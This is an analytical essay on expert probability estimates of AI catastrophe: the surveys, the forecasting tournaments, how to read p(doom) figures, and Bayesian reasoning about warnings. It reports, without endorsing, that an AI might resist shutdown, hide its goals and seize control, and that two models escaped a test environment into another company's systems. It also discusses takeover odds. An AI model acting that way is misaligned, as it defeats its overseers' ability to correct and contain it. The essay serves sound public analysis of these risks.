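# Expert estimates of AI catastrophe and how to judge warnings that sound strange

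## Who has warned of AI catastrophe, and what their probabilities mean

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Some researchers think artificial intelligence could cause one, and many of them estimate the probability as a single number, which they call p(doom), short for "probability of doom". Their estimates range from close to zero to almost certain.

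Outsiders' reactions to the claim have depended a good deal on who was making it. In June 2023 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in an essay on the website of his firm, a16z, that AI risk "has developed into a cult". In September 2026 the loudest warnings came from staff of Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, and Richard Seymour called these warnings advertising in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). In the same weeks, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, people outside the laboratories increasingly took the warnings as a safety alarm, as if Boeing's head of safety had told them before takeoff that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe.

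The claim had changed little. Seymour rejects it but gives a fair short version, which goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A machine can become very capable without acquiring good goals, and training may leave it with a goal that its designers never intended. Almost any goal then gives it reasons to avoid shutdown, gather resources and hide its goal until it can act. If it is by then more capable than the people overseeing it, they lose control, perhaps permanently. Many of those who worry about this also worry about misuse, such as someone using a powerful AI system to build a biological weapon that they could not have built alone.

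### The messengers

In the 2000s, the people who discussed AI catastrophe most were writing on mailing lists and blogs. Many were transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who never attended university, co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In 2009 he started LessWrong, a forum whose members called themselves rationalists and wrote at great length about probability, human bias and machines smarter than people. Bostrom moved in the same circles but held a post at Oxford. His book *Superintelligence* (2014), published by a university press, brought the argument to a much larger readership.

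Some of the people who took the argument seriously went on to found AI companies. According to The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!*, Sam Altman, Elon Musk and others set up OpenAI as a non-profit so that it would confront the dangers of machine intelligence. Some of its staff later came to fear that it cared more about the opportunities, and left to found Anthropic. So two of the companies whose warnings critics now see as hype grew out of ideas that once looked like the hobby of an odd subculture.

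In 2023 the warnings came from a wider group. In March Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and many AI researchers signed an open letter asking for a moratorium on more powerful systems. In May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks later won a Nobel prize, left Google. He cited his age but also warned that the technology was increasingly dangerous, as Harford (2026) recalls in *The problem with P(doom)*. At the end of that month the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* (Guzman, 2023) dates Andreessen's essay to a week later. In the essay he conceded that the "cult" had drawn in some actual industry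 experts.

On July 28, 2026, staff of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures on its first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 a day later (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. The letter came shortly after two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The signatories singled out the danger of AI systems that design their own successors faster than anyone can understand or control, but they gave no probability of extinction.

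The argument reached the general public that September, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic with a warning on X that drew 150 million views. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) describes the responses. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, which works on making AI systems pursue what their developers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the argument as a "doom loop". Later that month, Anthropic warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in the prospectus for its share sale, according to *Claude maker warns that advanced AI could be a 'catastrophic' threat* (Keverenge, 2026).

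### What the number states

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly someone believes a claim, whether or not frequencies exist to check it. An insurer can put the yearly chance of a house fire at 1 in 1,000 by counting past fires, but nobody can count extinctions by AI, so researchers base their figures on arguments and loose analogies. These figures still have a meaning, since someone who says 10% should find the claim about as credible as the claim that a blind draw from an urn of ten balls will produce the only black one.

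Expert estimates of AI catastrophe may rest on little evidence. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports both Hinton's estimate of 10% to 20% and his remark to CNN that anyone who gives such figures is "really just making a wild guess". Researchers may use 10% as shorthand for great uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but a passenger would take it to mean a measured failure rate.

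The figures also describe different events. Some speakers use "doom" to mean that every human dies, others that civilization collapses or that people lose control over their society. The mathematician Tim Gowers limits the word "x-risk" to extinction in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) distinguishes catastrophic risks, which affect roughly a tenth of the world's population or more but allow humanity to recover, from existential risks, from which humanity never recovers its full potential. A permanent dictatorship would therefore count as existential even if nobody died. A person could consistently give 30% to a permanent loss of control and 5% to extinction, and a journalist could quote either as that person's p(doom).

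| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time span |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, in Constantin | over 10% | AI kills all humans | next ten years |
| Geoffrey Hinton, in Axios | 10–20% | human extinction | none in Axios |
| Dario Amodei, in Axios | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none in Axios |
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety scientist, in Axios | 99.99% | "doom" | none in Axios |
| AI forecasting programs, in Harford | under 5% | AI kills about a tenth of humanity | by 2050 |

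Even insiders are vague about the outcome. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, wrote of "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)", and Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asked what could possibly be similarly bad. Permanent subjugation might qualify under the wider definition of existential risk. But Marks's readers could not know whether he meant this, so it would be unclear which outcomes a probability attached to the phrase covered.

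Some statements are also conditional. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote that he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) without better alignment than they have now. To turn that into a p(doom), one would have to multiply the probability of losing control in that case by the chance that people build superintelligence that way.

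Then there is the date. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger's "within the next decade" correctly, and a few lines later restates it as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". The resignation post that Hubinger was endorsing did speak of the end of the decade, which may be where the date came from. The slip matters more than it seems to. Suppose, for simplicity, that the risk is exactly 10% over ten years and the same in every year. Then the chance by the end of 2030 is only about 4%. Read the other way, 10% by the end of 2030 would imply more than 20% over the full ten years. (Hardly anyone in this debate thinks that the risk is the same every year. Most expect it to be concentrated around the arrival of superintelligence, which makes the date matter even more.)

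The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who has studied expert forecasts for decades, found that many are too vague for anyone to hold the forecaster to account. Harford explains that Tetlock's solution was to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Waiting works poorly for a forecast of human extinction, because nobody would be left to check it if it came true. So Tetlock is now involved in a project in which AI programs forecast AI disasters of increasing severity, starting with the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. The smaller disasters may happen while people are still around to check the forecasts. The programs put the probability of AI killing about a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050.

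We can tell whether two people disagree only once the outcome and the date are fixed. If AI kills everyone by 2036, it has also killed a tenth of humanity by 2050, so the forecasting programs' estimates for the second event imply a probability below 5% for the first. Hubinger puts the first above 10%, which is at least twice as high. Nobody can tell whether Amodei's estimate of 25% conflicts with Hinton's of 10% to 20%.

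### How far a warning should move a listener

Someone who hears Hubinger's figure doesn't have to adopt it. For the listener, the fact that he said it is a piece of evidence, and the standard rule for changing a belief in the light of evidence is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9. The rule is:

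posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Prior odds are the odds before the evidence comes in, and posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In symbols, for a claim H and evidence E:

$$\frac{P(H|E)}{P(\text{not }H|E)} = \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not }H)} \times \frac{P(E|H)}{P(E|\text{not }H)}$$

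Suppose a smoke alarm goes off at night, and the odds of a fire on any given night are 1 to 1,000. The alarm sounds with probability 0.9 if there is a fire, and with probability 0.01 if there is none, because steam or a failing battery can set it off. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.01, or 90, so the posterior odds are 90 to 1,000. The alarm therefore raises the probability of a fire from about 0.1% to about 8%, which means there is still probably no fire.

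Now the householder opens the bedroom door and smells smoke. If the smell is 20 times as likely with a fire as without one, the odds of a fire rise to 1,800 to 1,000, a probability of about 64%. Multiplying again is valid only when the second clue provides new evidence. A second alarm on the same ceiling would add almost nothing, because the same steam could set off both.

The likelihood ratio depends on how probable a warning is if the danger is real and how probable it is if the danger is not. An alarm that sounds every night, whether or not there is a fire, has a ratio of 1, so hearing it doesn't change the odds of a fire. People who call AI companies' warnings a sales pitch are in effect claiming that the companies would issue them whether or not the danger was real. If they are right, the warnings are not evidence for or against the danger, and anyone who lowers their estimate of the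 risk because a company warned of it needs a further argument.

The rule also accounts for part of the variation in people's estimates, because people who agree about the evidence can start from different odds. Take two people who agree that a piece of evidence has a likelihood ratio of 5. One starts at odds of 1 to 1,000 and ends at 1 to 200, or about 0.5%. The other starts at 1 to 10 and ends at 1 to 2, or 33%.

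### Three questions

People who argue about AI catastrophe often treat an answer to one of three questions as an answer to another: whether the speaker is credible, whether the claim is probable, and whether the claim is worth investigating.

Seymour separates the sincerity of the warnings from their truth better than his headline suggests. He doesn't doubt that the Anthropic researchers believe what they say, but he thinks they are wrong. In his view, a language model has no more internal goals than a thermostat, and talk of its "goals" only describes regularities that engineers have produced. The researchers' sincerity doesn't answer that objection. The usual reply is that a chess program needs no inner life to beat its opponent, so what matters is whether a system reliably steers towards an outcome. That seems right, but it leaves open whether trained systems will steer towards anything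 terrible. Andreessen, who also argues that AI cannot want anything because it is not alive, concedes that it is not sufficient to "identify the actors and impugn their motives", though he then impugns those motives at some length.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning can be both alarm and advertising. The risks can be real even if the people describing them stand to profit from a trillion-dollar share sale. Proof of a commercial motive would make the warning weaker evidence, but it would not make language models any more comparable to simple devices like thermostats.

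The answer to the third question depends on the stakes and on what an inquiry could achieve, as well as on the probability. An 8% chance of fire is reason enough to get out of bed. Gowers has answered the third question without answering the second. In 2026 he agreed to advise a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety, and he says he did so because he doesn't know how worried he ought to be. He calculates that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, though nobody has shown that they can. Benthall would add that the more mundane harms from AI are far more likely and compete for the same attention.

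The staff who signed the July letter were in a similar position. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many of them and told Nolan that they wanted the ability to pause, rather than a pause itself.

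## What experts say when asked for a probability

Hubinger volunteered his figure, and it is only one person's estimate. To find out what a profession believes, survey designers have to choose whom to ask, define the outcome, set a date and combine hundreds of answers into one number. Any of these decisions can change the result severalfold. In one experiment, changing the form of the question lowered the typical answer by a factor of several hundred thousand.

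### The survey of AI authors

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey. The team emailed people who had published at six leading AI research venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. Of the 18,459 people with working email addresses, 2,778 (15%) replied that October.

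Each respondent got one of three versions of a question about extinction, chosen at random. Half estimated the probability that "future AI advances" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and their median answer was 5%. A quarter got the same question with a 100-year limit, and their median was also 5%. The remaining quarter estimated the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%.

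This is odd because the version about control describes a narrower event, which can't be more probable than the general one. If people lose control of advanced AI and die out as a result, then AI advances have caused their extinction. No respondent saw more than one version, so the inconsistency is between groups, not within any one person's answers. The average was also higher for the version about control (19.4%) than for the general one (16.2%), and given how widely the answers varied, chance would rarely produce a gap of that size. AI Impacts had found the same pattern in 2022 with much smaller groups. Mentioning a mechanism probably makes the outcome easier to imagine.

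The general version has a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Five answers of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 65% would produce both figures. If the highest answer were 99% instead, the median would stay the same, but the mean would rise to 23%. Neither figure shows how much the respondents disagreed. Between 41% and 51% of them, depending on the version, gave 10% or more.

All three versions also combine extinction with disempowerment. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the organizers write that they don't know how much of the probability is for literal extinction. They suspect it may be a small part, because some respondents mentioned other outcomes in their written comments. So the common summary "AI researchers see a 5% chance of human extinction" is too strong.

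Respondents also had to imagine that machines could one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100% among possible long-run results, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was again 5%. The mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9%, even as the respondents' forecast for when such machines would be feasible moved from 2060 to 2047.

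The forecasts of dates depend even more on wording. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be able to do every *task* better than people, the combined answer gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every *occupation*, that date was 2116. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a gap of nearly 70 years is hard to justify. The dates also depend on how analysts process the answers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability, and the analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps call for judgement. The extinction questions are simpler to process because each person gives a single number.

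AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but its FAQ still lists those results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures are therefore the ones to quote, though they reflect what researchers thought in the year GPT-4 came out.

### Percentages and odds

The factor of several hundred thousand comes from a 2022 survey of college graduates by the Forecasting Research Institute. Graduates who answered in percentages put the risk at a median of 5%. Others first saw examples of improbable events, such as the 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million.

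Many people presumably think extinction by AI is possible but very unlikely, and have no number in mind until somebody asks for one. On a scale from 0 to 100, a low number like 2 or 5 seems to express that belief. But 5% is 1 in 20, which would seem absurdly high to someone who had just seen the odds of being killed by lightning. A reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 0.1% feels like a low estimate and 1 in 1,000 like a high one, though they are the same probability.

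The experiment changed both the format and the examples, so it is unclear which caused the effect. Another commenter suggested separating them by giving one group percentages with very improbable examples and another group odds with everyday examples, such as the 1-in-6 chance that a die lands on five.

How to interpret the 5% median depends heavily on whether AI researchers would react like the graduates. AI Impacts thinks they mostly wouldn't. A researcher who meant 0.0001% but felt obliged to give a whole number would enter 0 or 1, and it is hard to see why they would enter 5. Many respondents also gave 10% or 50%, which they can hardly have meant as tiny numbers. And researchers who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher figures than the rest, whereas their figures should have been lower if reflection made people see how small the risk was.

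These are good arguments against the idea that respondents had a tiny number in mind and wrote it down wrongly. They are less convincing for respondents who had no number in mind and took one from the scale in front of them. Testing that would require asking AI researchers the odds version of the question.

### Whether worried researchers answered more often

A more common complaint is that researchers who worry about AI were more likely to fill in the survey, which would make 5% too high for the profession as a whole. AI Impacts points out that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". About 15% of the people who opened the survey and looked at questions left without answering any, but they could have seen at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped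 out or skipped the extinction question was among the least worried, the median would be the answer now at the 45th percentile, which is also 5%.

Women were about a third less likely to reply than the average researcher, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of the people invited. Researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates also replied less often. They gave higher estimates of the risk, so their lower response rate makes the survey's figure too low, if anything.

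The best evidence that activists did not produce these estimates comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the matter. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Only about 10% called it a particular interest. Among those who answered "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for all respondents.

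Still, 85% of the people who received the invitation never replied, and the answers from the other 15% can't establish what they think. If all of them would have answered 0%, the median for the whole profession would be 0%. That would be a strange coincidence, since most of them can't have known that the survey had anything to do with extinction. In 2024 AI Impacts gave them a link where they could explain why they had declined. Twelve people used it, and two of them mentioned harms they expected from such research and wanted to prevent. One concern was that long-term risks would get attention at the expense of "systemic problems". People with that view are missing from every median, but there is little sign that there are many of them.

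Much of the 5% comes from respondents who had hardly thought about the matter and chose options such as "I can't remember thinking about this". This clears the survey of the charge of bias, but a number that people produce on the spot is poor evidence of how large the risk is. The survey still serves AI Impacts' main purpose, which was to test the assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and the results refute that assumption.

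For comparison, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports answers from a strongly self-selected sample, the audience of a Harvard event on the subject, to an adapted version of AI Impacts' general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% band and the mean was 50.5%. Most of the difference from the 2023 figure of 5% probably comes from who attends such an event. Part of it may come from offering bands instead of letting respondents give any number, from an addition to the wording, and from more than two years of progress in AI.

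### The 2022 tournament

A survey respondent spends perhaps a quarter of an hour on all the questions together. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022 to see what would happen if people spent months on them, argued with one another and had money at stake. Bridget Williams, who summarized some of the results with the institute, reports that 89 of the 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate short-term forecasts, and 80 were experts on various existential risks. (Rose Hadshar's summary of the AI results swaps the two numbers in its introduction, but its table lists 88 superforecasters, so Williams must have them the right way round.) About 30 of the experts specialized in AI.

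Participants first made forecasts on their own and wrote down their reasons. Then they joined teams, discussed the questions, revised their forecasts and wrote up the best arguments for the team's median and for higher and lower figures. The institute paid bonuses for rationales that persuaded others and improved their forecasts.

The tournament also had to reward accuracy on questions about 2050 and 2100 without making people wait that long, so it used a method called reciprocal scoring. Each participant gave a forecast and also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would forecast. Those who best predicted the others' forecasts got the best scores. The hope is that people who understand the arguments well can also predict what other thoughtful people will conclude.

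The institute defined extinction as AI killing everyone or reducing the world's population below 5,000. The median estimate of the probability of this by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. For a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. For extinction by 2030, the experts gave 1 in 5,000 and the superforecasters gave 1 in a million.

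The definition of the outcome affects even which risk people rank higher. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100 (4% against 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction (0.38% against 0.074%).

The tournament's figures also leave out permanent disempowerment, which AI Impacts counted. Some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to bother killing the millions of people in remote places. This is a reason to doubt that the population would fall below 5,000, but not a reason to think that humans would still be in charge of the world.

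After the tournament, the institute tested whether the superforecasters' estimates were lower because they doubted that powerful AI would arrive in time. It asked participants to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully substitute for human labour. Among the superforecasters who answered, the median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%. Among the experts it rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' median was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times, so the two groups must also have disagreed about what such AI would do.

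### Why nobody changed their mind

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views, despite four months of discussion and a reward for good arguments. The organizers had hoped the discussion would bring the groups together.

The format may be partly to blame. Participants who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement recalled teams of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. One had spent 90 minutes on a single forecast about a pandemic, and often waited more than a week for a response, having forgotten the reasoning by the time it came. Another had wanted to set up calls to find the source of the disagreements. A superforecaster complained elsewhere that the organizers had spread the discussion over 59 questions when a few central ones, such as how suddenly AI would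 pass human ability, would have been enough.

Even a perfect discussion might have left a gap between the two groups' estimates, because they probably started from very different odds. Many superforecasters saw the excitement about AI in 2022 as the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment several times before.

Both groups were also unusual. About 42% of the experts had been to a meetup of effective altruists, a movement in which many people worry about extinction by AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The experts also dropped out more often, at 51% compared with 19%. One commenter suggested that forecasting tournaments are normal for superforecasters, but that an expert who agrees to spend months arguing with strangers about the end of the world is probably more open to strange ideas than most colleagues. This seems plausible, and would mean the 3% overstates what AI experts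 in general would have said. But no one tested the participants' personalities, so it remains a guess.

Some participants may also have felt pressure to give lower estimates. The background material included earlier estimates of the risk, such as the philosopher Toby Ord's 10%. A participant whose own estimate was 22% suspected that others had treated Ord's as the "doomer" position and had not wanted to look even crazier by going above it.

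The forecasters with the best reciprocal scores gave lower figures for extinction by 2100. The median was 0.088% among the top-scoring fifth of superforecasters and 0.24% among the five best-scoring AI experts, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole. But Hadshar explains that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and that the two groups were about equally good at predicting the experts. Superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another, so a high score may show that someone knows the group well. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the short-term questions that have since been resolved.

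### Estimates from 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which puts new questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public at regular intervals. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the results of the ninth wave, from May 19 to June 10, 2026. Participants estimated the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, nearly the same outcome as in the tournament. This time they answered separately for a world in which AI progresses slowly until 2030 and is then only a capable assistant, and one in which it progresses rapidly and can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

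The median expert puts the probability of a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. For 2050 the figures are 1% and 5%, and for 2030 they are 0.08% and 1%. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether so many people would die, since some of them expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into action first.

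The 2% and 10% estimates assume slow and rapid progress respectively, so an overall estimate also depends on how likely each scenario is. For example, someone who gives rapid progress a 30% chance and treats every other case like slow progress would estimate 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%. Even the 10% estimate for rapid progress is below the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without any assumption about speed. The two groups were made up of different people, and the tournament drew heavily on effective altruists, so this difference doesn't show that experts became less worried as AI advanced. The panel's estimates also give no sign that experts in general have become more alarmed.

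The panel also shows that superforecasters don't dismiss every danger from AI. They gave a median probability of 70% to an event before the end of 2050 in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. The median was 62% among experts and 35% among the public. The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

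People who work on AI safety give far higher figures for the worst outcomes. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field, asked attendees for "the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Among the 59 people who agreed to have their answers published, the median was 25% and the mean 34%. The lowest answer was 5%, the same figure the median AI author gave in 2023. Nine people gave 70% or more, and the highest answer was 95%.

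It would be surprising if these numbers were low, because people who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of reducing it. The organizers say the sample probably leans towards people who already consider the danger serious. The respondents may still be right, since people who study a danger closely may know more about it, but we can't tell from the survey how much their estimates reflect knowledge and how much they reflect prior concern.

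The respondents also interpreted the question differently. One put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought need not make the future bad. Another would not call it disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on the future, even if humans as they exist today were gone. A third asked how much control most of us have over our time even now. The question also didn't mention AI, so a nuclear war that ended humanity would have counted.

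| Who answered, and when | Outcome | By when | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, October 2023 | AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | no date | 5% | 16.2% |
| 655 AI authors, October 2023 | the same | within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| 661 AI authors, October 2023 | inability to control AI causes the same | no date | 10% | 19.4% |
| 29 AI experts, tournament of 2022 | AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 2100 | 3% | |
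| 88 superforecasters, tournament of 2022 | the same | 2100 | 0.38% | |
| 30 AI experts, tournament of 2022 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2100 | 12% | |
| 88 superforecasters, tournament of 2022 | the same | 2100 | 2.13% | |
| Panel of experts, May–June 2026 | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, if progress to 2030 is slow | 2100 | 2% | |
| Panel of experts, May–June 2026 | the same, if progress to 2030 is rapid | 2100 | 10% | |
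| 59 AI safety leaders, February 2026 | extinction or permanent disempowerment, from any cause | before 2100 | 25% | 34.1% |

The useful comparisons are between rows that differ in only one respect. The tournament's AI experts thought it four times as likely that AI would kill a tenth of humanity as that it would kill nearly everyone. Their figure for extinction was eight times the superforecasters', although both groups had the same wording, date and months of discussion. The safety leaders' 25% is 66 times the superforecasters' 0.38%, but that ratio means very little because the people, the outcome and the year of asking all differ, though commentators could easily quote it to show that experts are hopelessly divided.

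### Individual estimates

Individual estimates vary even more. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists figures from 0% for Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, through about 50% for Hinton and Christiano, to almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. Such lists also differ on the same person's estimate. Axios puts Hinton at 10% to 20% and Yampolskiy at 99.99%, while the survey *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) puts Yampolskiy at 99%. Yampolskiy's two figures in these sources imply that humanity's chance of escape is 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100, a hundredfold difference.

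Figures also change meaning as people repeat them. *The Economics of p(doom)* gives Ord's 2020 estimate as about a one-in-six chance of human extinction by 2100. As Hadshar notes, Ord was estimating the risk of existential catastrophe, not only extinction, by 2120. His figure also covers all causes, with AI contributing about 10 percentage points. *The Economics of p(doom)* also quotes a mean of 5%, as of March 2026, from the forecasting website Metaculus. That figure is for human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 from any cause, so it is at most an upper limit on those forecasters' estimate of the risk from AI.

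At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Christiano said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. This time he named an outcome and a deadline, and he dropped the condition in his earlier statement. But he gave no number, and "high" is hard to convert into one because its meaning depends on the stakes. People would call a 1% risk high for a plane crash but tiny for a lost bet.

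A takeover is also a different event from extinction. In 2026, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris put the chance of a takeover within ten years at about 35%. He mostly agreed with his fellow researcher Ryan Greenblatt about what would happen to people afterwards, and Greenblatt thinks a takeover would have around a 25% chance of causing literal extinction. Multiplying the two gives about 9%, so quoting the 35% as a probability of extinction would overstate it fourfold. The 9% also covers a much longer period than ten years, because Greenblatt counts any extinction that a takeover causes in the 300 years after it.

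## How much such a probability is worth as evidence

All of these figures are personal judgements. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) conclude that governments should disregard them. They argue that nobody has a sound way to estimate the probability of an AI catastrophe. They don't object in principle to giving a probability to something that can happen only once, and they say they largely agree with Scott Alexander's defence of that practice in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*.

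### Where a probability could come from

The usual way to estimate a probability is to count outcomes in a set of similar past cases, called a reference class. A car insurer, for example, might take drivers in the same city and count how many had accidents. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. Political forecasters have a harder time finding a reference class, but even a Greek exit from the euro, which looked unique in 2015, resembled other cases of countries leaving international agreements.

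People have tried to estimate the chance of extinction by AI by comparing it to animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps us predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it, which is most of what we want to know. Counting the deaths AI has caused so far wouldn't help either. As titotal points out in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, there are too few for a good trendline, and the trend would describe today's systems when people are worried about future ones.

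A tested theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid end a civilization, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests worldwide. There is no comparable theory for AI. Some forecasters have estimated how much computing power human-level AI needs by comparing it with the brain, but the comparison is unreliable, and even a perfect estimate wouldn't show whether people could control such an AI.

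That leaves the forecaster's own judgement, which we might trust if the forecaster had been right often enough before. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record doesn't help us judge forecasts of very rare events. They imagine a forecaster F who always knows the true probability, and a forecaster G who also knows it but never goes below 1%. G gives a one-in-a-million event a probability of 1%, which is ten thousand times too high. But such events hardly ever happen, so the error barely worsens G's score. We would need about a hundred million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that F would do better under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Under the Brier score, which uses the squared error, we would need about a trillion.

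These enormous numbers come partly from the set-up. F and G answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, so luck on the ordinary questions hides the small difference on the rare ones. Comparing forecasters on the same rare events is much quicker. Suppose two people judge the same 300 unrelated events, and one gives each event a probability of 1% while the other gives each one in a million. If none happens, the first forecaster gave that result a probability of 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%, and the second gave it almost 100%, which is a likelihood ratio of about 20 in favour of the second.

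So Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they call this kind of exaggeration "empirically undetectable". Still, detecting it would require asking about hundreds of unlikely, unrelated events, and it isn't clear that skill at judging them would carry over to AI. Few people, for example, would believe someone with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published figures are too high. People who think AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. The logarithmic score also encourages higher estimates, because a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens gets an infinite penalty. They mention that there are also reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk, but leave them out because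 they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict people's freedom. That may be a good rule for politics, but it doesn't show whether the estimates are too high or too low.

### Does every policy imply a probability?

A common reply is that governments can't do without probabilities, because whatever they decide, they act as if the risk were above or below some level. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would remove a tenth of the risk of a catastrophe that would do $10 trillion of damage. If p is the probability of the catastrophe, the measure is worth its cost when

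$$p \times 0.1 \times \$10\ \text{trillion} > \$1\ \text{billion}$$

which means when p is above 0.1%. A government that adopts the measure acts as if the risk were higher than that, and one that rejects it acts as if the risk were lower.

The reply is a fair criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice. They want governments to adopt policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible" and to reject restrictions on AI development. A government that followed this advice would reject every measure whose only benefit was to prevent a catastrophe, just as it would if it were certain the risk was zero. One reader of the essay asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so unsure about the risk yet so sure that restrictions are unnecessary and would probably make it worse. The same reader thought policies should also be helpful if the risk turns out to be high.

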